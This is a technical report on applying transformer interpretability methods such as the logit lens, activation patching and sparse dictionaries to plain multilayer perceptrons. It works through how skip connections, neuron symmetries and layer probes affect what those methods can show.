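# Applying transformer interpretability methods to plain multilayer perceptrons

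## Plain multilayer perceptrons, transformers and the three methods

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network made of a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. A final matrix turns the result into a score for each possible answer. Engineers use MLPs on their own for classification and regression. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain an MLP in every layer.

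Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network computes its answers by examining its weights and internal values as well as its inputs and outputs. This report covers three of its methods. The logit lens converts a network's intermediate state into a provisional prediction. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the network into another and records how the output changes. Sparse feature dictionaries express a layer's many values as a sum of a few components that a person may be able to name.

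Researchers know all three methods best from language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces circuit analysis, the search for the parts of a network that jointly produce some behaviour, to work on image classifiers. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus displayed what the filters of a convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters across an image) had learned, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed the "circuits" programme on InceptionV1, another convolutional network. Researchers then turned to transformers, where they developed most of the present toolkit. Barez and colleagues ask whether its concepts and findings are specific to transformers or apply to neural computation more generally. They consider convolutional networks, recurrent and state-space models, and diffusion models, but not plain MLPs. Plain MLPs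 make a clean test because they lack most of the transformer components that analysts use, so a method that works on them cannot depend on those missing components.

### Three architectures

Call the input x and set h_0 = x. A plain MLP with L hidden layers computes

`h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l-1) + b_l)` for l = 1, ..., L

`logits = U h_L`

Here W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, b_l is its offset (the bias), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector h_l holds the layer's activations, and each of its coordinates is a neuron. The readout matrix U has one row per class and produces one score, or logit, for each. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. A network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of digits might take 784 inputs, pass them through layers of 200 and 100 neurons, and end with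 a U of ten rows and 100 columns.

Layer l receives only h_(l-1). If the third layer uses some information about the input, the second layer's output must contain it. The widths may also change from layer to layer, as in the digit example.

A ReLU layer has what researchers call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a purely linear network. There, one could rotate the hidden vector, undo the rotation in the next weight matrix and leave every output unchanged, so no single coordinate need mean anything. An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom to rotate the hidden vector without changing the outputs.

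A residual MLP keeps the feed-forward blocks but adds skip connections:

`h_0 = E x`

`h_l = h_(l-1) + V_l ReLU(W_l h_(l-1) + b_l)`

`logits = U h_L`

The matrix E maps the input to a fixed width d, and V_l maps each block's output back to that width so that the network can add it to a running vector. The final vector is therefore h_0 plus the output of every block. Elhage and colleagues, writing about transformers in 2021, named this running vector the residual stream, and blocks are usually said to "read from" it and "write to" it. Its coordinates have no special status, unlike the neurons inside a block, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

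Because U is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for h_0 and one for each block. Direct logit attribution computes these terms. For class w, a block's term is the dot product of its output and the row of U for w. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a logit's value is only meaningful relative to the others, and researchers often attribute the difference between two logits.

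A transformer works on a sequence. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, gives each token a vector, and keeps a separate residual stream for every position in the text. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, gives the sizes for the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of width 1,600, and 48 layers. Leaving normalisation aside, each layer makes two additions to the stream:

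`h' = h + Attn(h)`

`h_next = h' + MLP(h')`

Attention moves information between positions. At position i, an attention head compares a query vector computed from that position with key vectors computed from positions up to and including i. It turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a weighted mixture of linearly mapped vectors from those positions' streams to stream i. The attention weights depend on the text, so the head can draw on different positions for different inputs. The MLP block processes each position separately, with the same learned weights at every position. Without attention and normalisation, a transformer would be a set of identical residual MLPs, one per position.

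Normalisation rescales the vector before each block. The common form, layer normalisation, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step nonlinear, so analysts usually hold the standard deviation fixed for a given input, which leaves a linear map plus a shift.

The remaining difference is in the readout. A language model's U, called the unembedding, has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so its output can be read as a ranked list of words. GPT-2 reuses its input embedding matrix, transposed, as U. A digit classifier's U has ten rows, and the U of a network that predicts a single number has one.

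### The logit lens

The logit lens exploits the fact that every intermediate vector in a transformer has the same width as the last one. Instead of waiting for h_L, one computes

`logits_l = U h_l`

and reads off what the network would predict if it stopped at layer l. In *interpreting GPT* the author did this for GPT-2 on passages of text, layer by layer and position by position, and compared each layer with the final output in several ways: the top word at that layer, the rank there of the word that finally won, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The post also carries a warning in its choice of name. A lens extracts one kind of information, and the activations may hold other information that does not show up as scores over words.

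The tuned lens, which Barez and colleagues credit to Belrose and colleagues, adds a trained correction for each layer. It computes U(A_l h_l + c_l) and fits the matrix A_l and the offset c_l to bring the result as close as possible to the network's own final distribution. A linear probe replaces U with a new linear classifier, which the researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech or an image's class. Alain and Bengio used such probes to follow how representations change through the layers of deep networks.

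### Activation patching

The procedure needs two inputs. Run the network on a source input and store the activations of some component. Run it again on a target input, but overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones and let everything downstream recompute. The effect is

`M(normal output) - M(output after the swap)`

where M is a number that summarises the output, often the difference between two logits. In the illustration that Ferrando and colleagues use, a block's output from the source run goes into the target run, and the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France".

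Researchers can take the replacement values from a second input or a run with added noise, average them over many inputs, or set them to zero. Zeros and noise are riskier because they can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it ordinarily works. Putting values from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether the component is needed for the right answer, while the reverse swap tests whether it is enough to restore the right answer.

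The technique reached language models under several names at about the same time. Ferrando and colleagues list causal mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues, 2020), interchange interventions (Geiger and colleagues, 2020 and 2021) and causal tracing (Meng and colleagues, 2022). Geiger's version tests a proposed algorithm whose variables are supposed to correspond to particular activations. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c, and that a certain group of neurons holds a + b. If the target input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 0, 5, replacing the group's target activations with its source activations should change the network's answer from 6 to 7, the source's a + b plus the target's c. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

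### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Single neurons are often hard to describe simply because they respond to unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the InceptionV1 image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One candidate cause is superposition, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. A layer of d neurons has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so the features interfere when there are more than d of them. If only a few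 are active on any given input, the interference stays small enough for the network to distinguish them.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculation. A single on-or-off neuron helps to predict four equally likely and mutually exclusive outcomes, A to D. If it fires only for A, the network predicts A correctly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss that classifiers and language models use, and the preference may not arise under a squared-error loss.

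A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the separate directions if they exist. It is a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than the activation vector h that it takes as input:

`f = ReLU(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e)`

`ĥ = W_d f + b_d`

`loss = ||h - ĥ||² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)`

The first term of the loss favors an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The second, the sparsity penalty, favors using few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. A count of active features would be a more direct penalty, but gradient descent can't minimize it because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and designers typically fix their length at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making f any sparser.

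The approach descends from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in 1996. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from the 512 ReLU neurons in the MLP block of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Cunningham and colleagues were independently working on the same approach. Bricken's group also tried classical dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because it scales to large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access.

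An SAE describes what a layer contains but leaves open how the layer produced it. That gap is the reason for the transcoder, which has the same shape as an SAE and a different target. Its input is the input x of an MLP block, and it has to predict the block's output:

`loss = ||MLP(x) - TC(x)||² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)`

TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for the block, in which each feature has one vector that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the output when active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They credit the original suggestion to Templeton and colleagues and to Li and colleagues.

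### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of feed-forward networks provide evidence of very different strengths. A derivation from the equations establishes what a method can or cannot mean for every network of a given form, but it does not determine which weights training will find. Layer-by-layer measurements with a lens or a probe show where information is available. They cannot show that later layers use it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a layer may carry leftover information that no later layer uses.

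Interventions such as patching directly test what a network uses, because they change its activations and measure the effect on its output. A large effect is good evidence that the component matters on the inputs tested. A null result is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may have a second route to the same answer. Even when swapping activations changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts, other algorithms may also fit. For very small networks, researchers can check this by enumerating candidate explanations and counting how many pass the same tests.

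Tasks with a known mathematical structure, such as modular arithmetic, allow a different check, because researchers can work out in advance what a correct algorithm would have to compute and look for traces of it in the trained network. However, these problems are much tidier than real ones. Dictionary methods train a substitute for the network, either an SAE or a transcoder, which raises what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal means, so a feature of the substitute may not be a feature of the network it imitates.

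Explanations drawn from the weights do not depend on any particular input. Dunefsky and colleagues emphasize this advantage because patching on one example cannot reveal what else might activate a feature. The weights of a larger network may still be impossible to interpret. Case studies of networks with practical uses test this kind of question, but each covers only one network, which the researchers chose.

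## What each method needs from the architecture

The logit lens and direct logit attribution depend more on skip connections than on any other transformer component that a plain MLP lacks, because skip connections make the final hidden vector a sum with one term per block. The consequences for both methods follow from the equations alone, so they hold for any weights, trained or random.

### A sum of blocks or a product of layers

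Let F_l(h) = V_l ReLU(W_l h + b_l) be the output of block l in a residual MLP. The final vector is h_0 plus all the block outputs, so multiplying by the readout matrix gives

`logits = U h_0 + U F_1(h_0) + U F_2(h_1) + ... + U F_L(h_(L-1))`

Each term after U h_0 is one block's direct contribution to the logits. The equation is exact whatever F_l computes, because it relies only on each block adding its output to the stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, U is the identity matrix, h_0 = (1, 0), block 1 adds (2, -1) and block 2 adds (0, 2). The logits are (3, 1), so class 1 leads by 2. Of that lead, h_0 contributes 1, block 1 contributes 3 and block 2 contributes -2.

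A plain MLP never adds one layer's output to another's. For a given input, ReLU acts as an on-off gate on each neuron. Let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer l that is active on that input and a 0 for every other neuron. Leaving out the biases,

`logits = U D_L W_L D_(L-1) W_(L-1) ... D_1 W_1 x`

In a plain MLP, each layer is a factor in a product, so the output can't be divided into a share from each layer, just as no particular part of a 3-by-4 rectangle's area comes from its width. Biases add terms, but the matrices of all later layers multiply those terms too.

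The last hidden layer is the exception because each logit is a weighted sum of its activations, so neuron j adds U_cj times its activation to the logit of class c. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the same observation about the last MLP block of a transformer and say it makes that layer easier to analyze. In the digit classifier with layers of 200 and 100 neurons, the 100 neurons of the second layer have exact shares in the ten logits, but the 200 neurons of the first layer do not.

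Gates also show how the two architectures route information. If an analyst holds the gates of a residual MLP at their values for one input, and again leaves out the biases, each block multiplies the stream by (I + V_l D_l W_l), where I is the identity matrix. With two blocks the product expands into four terms:

`h_2 = h_0 + V_1 D_1 W_1 h_0 + V_2 D_2 W_2 h_0 + V_2 D_2 W_2 V_1 D_1 W_1 h_0`

A signal can take four paths through a network with two residual blocks. It can skip both blocks, pass through only the first, pass through only the second, or pass through both in turn. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes image classifiers with skip connections in this way. A network with n residual blocks has 2^n such paths, while a plain network has only one.

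They add that a plain network also splits into paths if one follows individual neurons. In the digit classifier, 15.68 million paths (784 × 200 × 100) lead from the pixels to each logit. But every path passes through both hidden layers, so no group of paths belongs to the first layer alone.

Veit and colleagues showed the difference by deleting one layer or block at a time from trained networks, without retraining. They used a 15-layer VGG network, which is a plain convolutional design, and a 110-layer residual network, both trained on the small labelled photographs of CIFAR-10. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect, and deleting any other block had no noticeable effect. Even with 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, which leaves about one in a thousand of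 the paths through the network, the error stayed around 0.2. Both networks are convolutional, but the explanation depends on the skip connections, which add each block's output to a sum, so deleting one block leaves the other terms in place.

### Direct logit attribution

In a transformer, the sum includes the attention layers. A normalisation step also comes between h_L and U, so the shares add up only if the analyst holds that step's standard deviation fixed at its value in the run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation. It is harmless for dividing up a logit the network has already produced, but it matters more when using a block's share to predict the output without that block, because removing the block would also change the standard deviation.

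*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a particular word, and uses the method to split that word's logit into contributions from attention and from the feed-forward blocks. In the late layers, the feed-forward blocks contributed +9.7 in runs where the model complied and +12.4 in runs where it used the word anyway. Attention contributed -1.2 and -0.8, respectively. In a plain MLP, the only parts that can be compared this way are the neurons of the last hidden layer.

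The blocks' shares add up in logits but not in probabilities. With two classes, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured class from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it by another 2 adds only 0.10. Two blocks with equal shares can therefore have very different effects on the probability, depending on which one the analyst counts first. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes crediting each layer with the change in probability between successive stream states, as read through the final normalisation and U. The credits sum exactly to the total change, but they depend on which layers the analyst includes and leave out whatever a layer contributes through later blocks. The paper checks the arithmetic on a small Llama model and proposes, but does not run, an experiment to test whether the credits identify the layers that matter. The method also assumes, as the logit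 lens does, that every intermediate state can sensibly be read through U.

### The logit lens and the choice of coordinates

In a residual network without a final normalisation, the lens reading U h_l is the output the network would give if every block after l added nothing. The reading has no equivalent meaning in a plain MLP, because if a later layer outputs zero, the logits are zero too. To obtain U h_l, one has to replace the remaining layers with the identity map, and nothing in the architecture makes the identity a natural replacement.

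Often the calculation isn't even possible. In the digit classifier, U has 100 columns and h_1 has 200 entries, so the product U h_1 is undefined. Veit and colleagues had the same problem in their deletion experiment, so they gave every layer of their VGG network 128 channels, which let them remove any layer.

Equal widths solve only part of the problem, since the neurons of a hidden layer have no fixed order or scale. Take a matrix S that permutes the neurons of layer l, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. Because ReLU(Sz) = S ReLU(z), the changes

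`W_l → S W_l,   b_l → S b_l,   W_(l+1) → W_(l+1) S^(-1)`

turn h_l into S h_l and leave every later value as it was (for the last hidden layer, U takes the place of W_(l+1)). The network computes the same function, but the lens now reads U S h_l in place of U h_l.

The smallest example has two layers of two neurons. Suppose W_2 and U are both the identity matrix, the biases are zero, and some input gives h_1 = (3, 1). The table shows the results for that input before and after two changes to layer 1, each with the matching change to the columns of W_2.

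| Network | h_1 | Rows of W_2 | Logits | Lens reading U h_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Layer-1 neurons swapped | (1, 3) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Second neuron multiplied by 5 | (3, 5) | (1, 0) and (0, 1/5) | (3, 1) | (3, 5) |

All three networks produce the same output for every input, and here they give class 1 a probability of 88 percent. The lens matches this in the original network but gives 88 percent to class 2 in the other two. Its reading therefore depends on the arbitrary order and scale of the neurons.

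The neurons in each hidden layer can be reordered and rescaled separately from those in other layers without changing the network's output, as long as the next layer's weights compensate. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent positive scales for a layer of d neurons. Reordering works with any activation function that acts on neurons one at a time. Rescaling requires ReLU or a similar function, and fails for sigmoid and tanh. The logits can't be reordered or rescaled this way because, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) points out, no later layer could compensate.

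Standard training gives no reason to expect the neurons of successive layers to line up. A layer's initial weights are usually independent draws from one distribution, so every ordering of its neurons is equally likely at the start. Gradient descent and Adam update a neuron the same way whatever its position in the layer, so a trained network is no more likely to arise than the same network with the neurons in a layer reordered.

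Averaging the lens over all orderings of the neurons in layer l replaces each entry of h_l with the layer's mean activation m, so the lens logit for class c becomes m times the sum of row c of U. The input affects this average only through m. In a particular network, the lens may match the output by chance on some inputs, but nothing makes it do so systematically. An unusual initialisation could change this. For instance, if every W_l started near the identity matrix, neuron 5 of one layer would initially connect mainly to neuron 5 of the next.

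Training can fix the scales more easily than the order. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study when the function computed by a network with one hidden layer determines the similarities between its hidden vectors, measured by the dot products of activations for different inputs. They prove that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can fix these similarities, with features weighted by their contribution to the function. Without such a rule, networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns.

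In one of their constructions, a neuron has outgoing weights of zero, so it changes the hidden vector but has no effect on the output. If such a neuron is in layer 1 of a plain MLP, it still contributes to the lens reading U h_1. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce other symmetries in some networks, and notes that researchers don't know in general when reordering and rescaling are the only ones. Any further symmetry can only make the lens reading less certain.

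A trained readout avoids this difficulty. If a linear probe Q predicts a label from h_l, then Q S^(-1) makes the same predictions from S h_l, so reordering and rescaling don't change the best accuracy a probe can reach. A tuned lens can also undo S, and with a rectangular matrix it can map between layers of different widths. Both methods add a trained matrix that isn't part of the network, so their results depend partly on that training.

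In a residual network, the same problem does not arise. An analyst can still change coordinates, and with far more freedom than ReLU permits, because any invertible matrix R will do. The change has to apply everywhere at once, however:

`E → R E,   W_l → W_l R^(-1),   V_l → R V_l,   U → U R^(-1)`

If an invertible matrix R changes the basis of the stream, every h_l becomes R h_l and U becomes U R^(-1), so the lens computes U R^(-1) R h_l, which equals U h_l. For example, if U is the identity and the stream holds (3, 1), swapping the stream's two coordinates also swaps the columns of U, and the reading remains (3, 1). Reordering the ReLU neurons inside a block has no effect either, since V_l recombines them before the block adds its output to the stream.

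Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this freedom on a trained language model. They replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike, then applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from the residual stream and the inverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it. The loss, which was 3.02 nats before the rotation, changed by less than it varies between training runs from different random starts.

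The experiment was prompted by the unexplained finding that, in a model with 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, although nothing in the architecture distinguishes them from the others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately. The lens is unaffected because its output does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

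Matching the hidden layers of two separately trained plain MLPs takes a separate reordering and rescaling for each layer. McCann, an independent researcher, reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) that separately trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation of the whole residual stream, which a single matrix per pair of models removes. The models were small, the largest being Pythia-70m.

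A lens reading that doesn't depend on coordinates can still predict the final output poorly, because later blocks may transform what an earlier block wrote. The agreement between the lens and the output has to be measured at each depth.

### Patching and the choice of site

Activation patching needs only activations that an analyst can overwrite, which any network has. The difficulty in a plain MLP is choosing which ones. Call the part of the network after layer l G_l, so that logits = G_l(h_l). If the analyst replaces all of h_l in the target run with its value from the source run, the output is

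`G_l(h_l of the source) = logits of the source`

Patching a whole layer of a plain multilayer perceptron gives the source input's answer, at every layer and for every pair of inputs. Take a network that adds three numbers, with 1, 2, 3 as the target input and 4, 0, 5 as the source. Patching the whole first layer changes the answer from 6 to 9, and so does patching the whole second or tenth layer, whether or not any of them computes the sum of the first two numbers. Researchers often use a normalised score, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully carries over the source's answer. That score would be 1 at every layer.

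The result is trivial because the patch covers every route from the input to the output. A residual MLP has such sites too. Patching the whole stream after block l also reproduces the source's output, because the later blocks read nothing else. But the analyst can patch one block's contribution instead:

`h_l = h_(l-1) of the target + F_l of the source`

The skip connection still carries the target's information past the patch, so the output depends on how much block l matters. In a transformer, the analyst also chooses which position to patch. Replacing the stream at only one position shows whether the information the network needs is at that position by that layer.

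*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses position patching on small transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 (the rank is a whole number that describes the curve's rational solutions). The input positions correspond to prime numbers. For each layer and position, the paper copies the residual stream from a rank-0 run into a rank-1 run and measures how far the logit difference moves toward its rank-0 value. At the first layer, patches at the primes 31, 13 and 19 had the largest effects. At the second, the entire effect appeared at a single special position. If the network reads its answer only from that position, whole-layer patching in a plain MLP would give the same result as this second-layer patch, because both replace everything the output depends on.

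In a plain MLP, the analyst has to patch single neurons, groups of neurons, or directions that combine neurons, and there are too many candidates to test them all. A layer of 100 neurons has 2^100 subsets, about 10^30, and infinitely many directions. By contrast, the architecture of GPT-2's largest version, which has 48 layers, supplies a list of 960 attention and MLP outputs to patch on a ten-token prompt. Patching part of a layer also produces a mixture of two runs that the next layer may never have received before. This can happen in a transformer too, but a plain MLP has no larger informative site to patch first.

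Unlike the lens, neuron patching is unaffected by reordering or rescaling the neurons. If a neuron's output is multiplied by 5 and its outgoing weights are divided by 5, its source and target values both grow fivefold and the patch has the same effect as before. Rescaling can change the effect of a patch along a direction that mixes several neurons, because it changes which directions are orthogonal to that one and therefore what the patch leaves unchanged.

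An SAE needs only a layer's activations, and a transcoder needs only a layer's inputs and outputs, so both fit a plain MLP. Their features also depend on the scale of each neuron, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 5 makes the same relative error count 25 times as much in the squared-error loss. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore yield different features.

In a residual network, an analyst can patch the connection between any two blocks. The input to block l is a sum that includes the output of every earlier block, so the analyst can replace one block's output in that sum and nowhere else. Elhage and colleagues describe the matrix W_l V_k as a set of "virtual weights" between blocks k and l, even if many other blocks lie between them. A network of 48 blocks has 1,128 such pairs, while a plain MLP with 48 layers has direct connections only between its 47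 adjacent pairs. Layer 1 of the MLP influences layer 3 only through W_3 D_2 W_2, and D_2 changes with the input.

More connections also have a drawback, because they all share one residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, as do the neurons in later layers. They expect such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret. A hidden layer in a plain MLP has fewer demands on it because it feeds only the next layer.

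### What attention adds for the analyst, and what it costs

Position lets the analyst identify where information came from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a token's logit by layer, attention head and the earlier position the head drew on, so the analyst can trace part of a prediction back to a particular word in the prompt. An MLP block has no comparable index. Its input is one vector, which may already combine all the information gathered so far.

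Attention also separates two computations that a ReLU layer mixes together. In each head, one determines which positions to draw on and the other determines what to copy from them. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record the attention weights, then holding them fixed. In an attention-only transformer, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, setting normalisation aside.

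For a one-layer model, this let researchers read the weights as rules linking an earlier word, the current word and the next one. It also explained some errors. Because a head stores the two computations separately, a head that makes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

Fixing the gates D_l has a similar effect in a plain ReLU MLP. For a given input, and for nearby inputs that leave the gates unchanged, the logits are exactly a linear function of x plus a constant from the biases. But gates are harder to interpret than attention patterns. An attention pattern shows that one word drew on another, whereas a gate pattern for the digit classifier is a list of 300 unlabelled zeros and ones. Transformers with MLP blocks have this problem too, and Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out of most of their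 analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

Attention patterns can mislead, however. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention shows where a network may route information, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. In the elliptic-curve transformers, for example, the primes with the largest patching effects were not the ones that received the most attention, so an analyst relying on the attention pattern would have picked the wrong inputs.

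Interpreting a transformer also involves practical difficulties. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's copying matrix, written out token by token, has about 2.5 billion entries. In deeper models, heads build on one another, so one head's pattern may make sense only in light of an earlier head's output. Position patching works cleanly only if the two prompts line up. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) uses sentences in which one person gives an object to another, and keeps every name to a single token at a fixed position. A plain MLP with a fixed-size input doesn't need this alignment work, because its input slots always correspond.

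### Additive updates are not linearity

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and many researchers have since used this to explain why the logit lens and similar tools work. John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a sum of the block outputs, but adding a vector v to it at layer q does not change the final vector by v, or by any simple function of v. Every later block receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, normalisation adds a further nonlinearity, and attention also draws on other positions.

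A stream with a single number shows the consequence for direct logit attribution. Let h_0 = 1 and U = 1. Block 1 adds 3, and block 2 adds ReLU(h - 2). After block 1 the stream holds 4, so block 2 adds 2 and the output is 6. Direct logit attribution correctly splits the output into 1 + 3 + 2, which gives block 1 a direct share of 3. Without block 1, the stream holds 1, block 2 adds nothing, and the output falls to 1. Block 1 therefore has a total effect of 5, which patching or deleting the block measures.

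In a real transformer the gap has several sources, which *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists for attention heads. The final normalisation rescales a head's output, and later heads may amplify or cancel it. The paper argues that a trained linear map could in principle correct for both. Later MLP blocks may also transform the output so that it favours the answer only after a nonlinear step, which no linear readout of the earlier stream can detect.

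Hewitt notes that a network without skip connections is "linear" in the same sense. One can write each layer of a plain MLP as a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. This shows that being a sum proves little by itself, but the two architectures still differ for attribution, because every block of a residual network has a direct share in the output and the earlier layers of a plain MLP have none. The argument about coordinates also stands, since it relies on all the blocks reading and writing in the same basis, not on their effects adding up.

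The objection undercuts the claim that the lens must show what the network is "going to say" at layer l. That claim requires the map from layer l to the final layer to be linear, and it isn't. Hewitt accepts that the last step is log-linear, meaning that the log probabilities are linear in the final vector apart from a normalising term. This is also true of a plain classifier with a softmax output.

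He also accepts that additive interventions in the stream often work to some extent in practice, and suggests that skip connections may help training find functions that use the stream additively. He thinks results should establish this, for example by showing that adding a vector to the stream steers a model better than a well-written prompt does.

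## Predictions read from intermediate layers, with and without skip connections

The equations determine when it makes sense to apply a network's readout matrix to an intermediate layer, but not how much of the final answer is available there after training. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2016, at first on image classifiers, some of which had no skip connections.

### Linear probes by depth

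Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained one linear probe per layer. For layer k, the probe computes

`softmax(Q h_k + q)`

and training adjusts Q and q to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the true labels. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network, so the measurement leaves the network unchanged. The fit has no misleading local minima either, because this loss is a convex function of Q and q.

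In a network without skip connections, no layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it, so when the probe's error falls with depth, the information has become easier for a linear function to extract.

One of their networks was a small classifier for MNIST handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no skip connections. After training, the probe error fell at every step through the network except one, where it rose slightly. Much of this drop was already present before training. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 8 percent of test images, and the network's randomly initialized layers reduced that to 2 percent, with most of the gain coming from the first ReLU.

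The pattern was the same in Inception v3, which joins the outputs of parallel branches but has no additive skip connections. Its probes classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and their error fell at almost every successive layer. These probes are harder to compare with one another because each used 1,000 randomly chosen values from its layer, and the layers ranged in size from about 4,000 values to more than 400,000.

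ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet, has skip connections and 16 residual blocks in four stages. The image shrinks and the number of channels grows between stages. A probe on the input had an error of 0.99.

| Channels | Residual blocks | Probe error after the stage's first block | Probe error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
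| 2,048 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Probe error therefore falls with depth whether or not a network has skip connections. Alain and Bengio did not train the same architecture with and without skip connections, so their results can't show how much these connections affect how quickly the error falls.

Alain and Bengio also asked whether the successive layers of a ResNet refine one representation or replace it with a new one. The probes can't answer this, because each layer gets its own newly trained Q, so the error could fall whether the representation is refined or replaced. The later probes also received more input values, because pooling each channel over the whole image left 256 values in the first stage and 2,048 in the last.

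Their only experiment on a mostly plain MLP used 128 fully connected layers of 128 neurons, chosen because a network that deep could not be trained on MNIST in the usual way. Adding one long skip connection around the first half made it trainable. Probes then showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, although its weights were not zero. A plain MLP has no skip connections, so its signal must pass through every layer.

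### Refinement and replacement

Testing for refinement requires applying one fixed classifier to several layers. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, did this and explained why skip connections should favour refinement. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a hidden vector h. If a block adds a small vector F(h), then to first order

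`ℒ(h + F(h)) ≈ ℒ(h) + F(h) · ∇ℒ(h)`

where ∇ℒ(h) is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Applying this to every block after layer l gives

`ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + Σ F_j(h_(j-1)) · ∇ℒ(h_(j-1))`, summed over j = l+1, ..., L

Training reduces the left-hand side. One way to do so is to make each dot product negative, so that every block moves the hidden vector in a direction that lowers the loss computed with the final classifier. Each block then acts like a step of gradient descent on the hidden vector, which Jastrzębski and colleagues call iterative inference.

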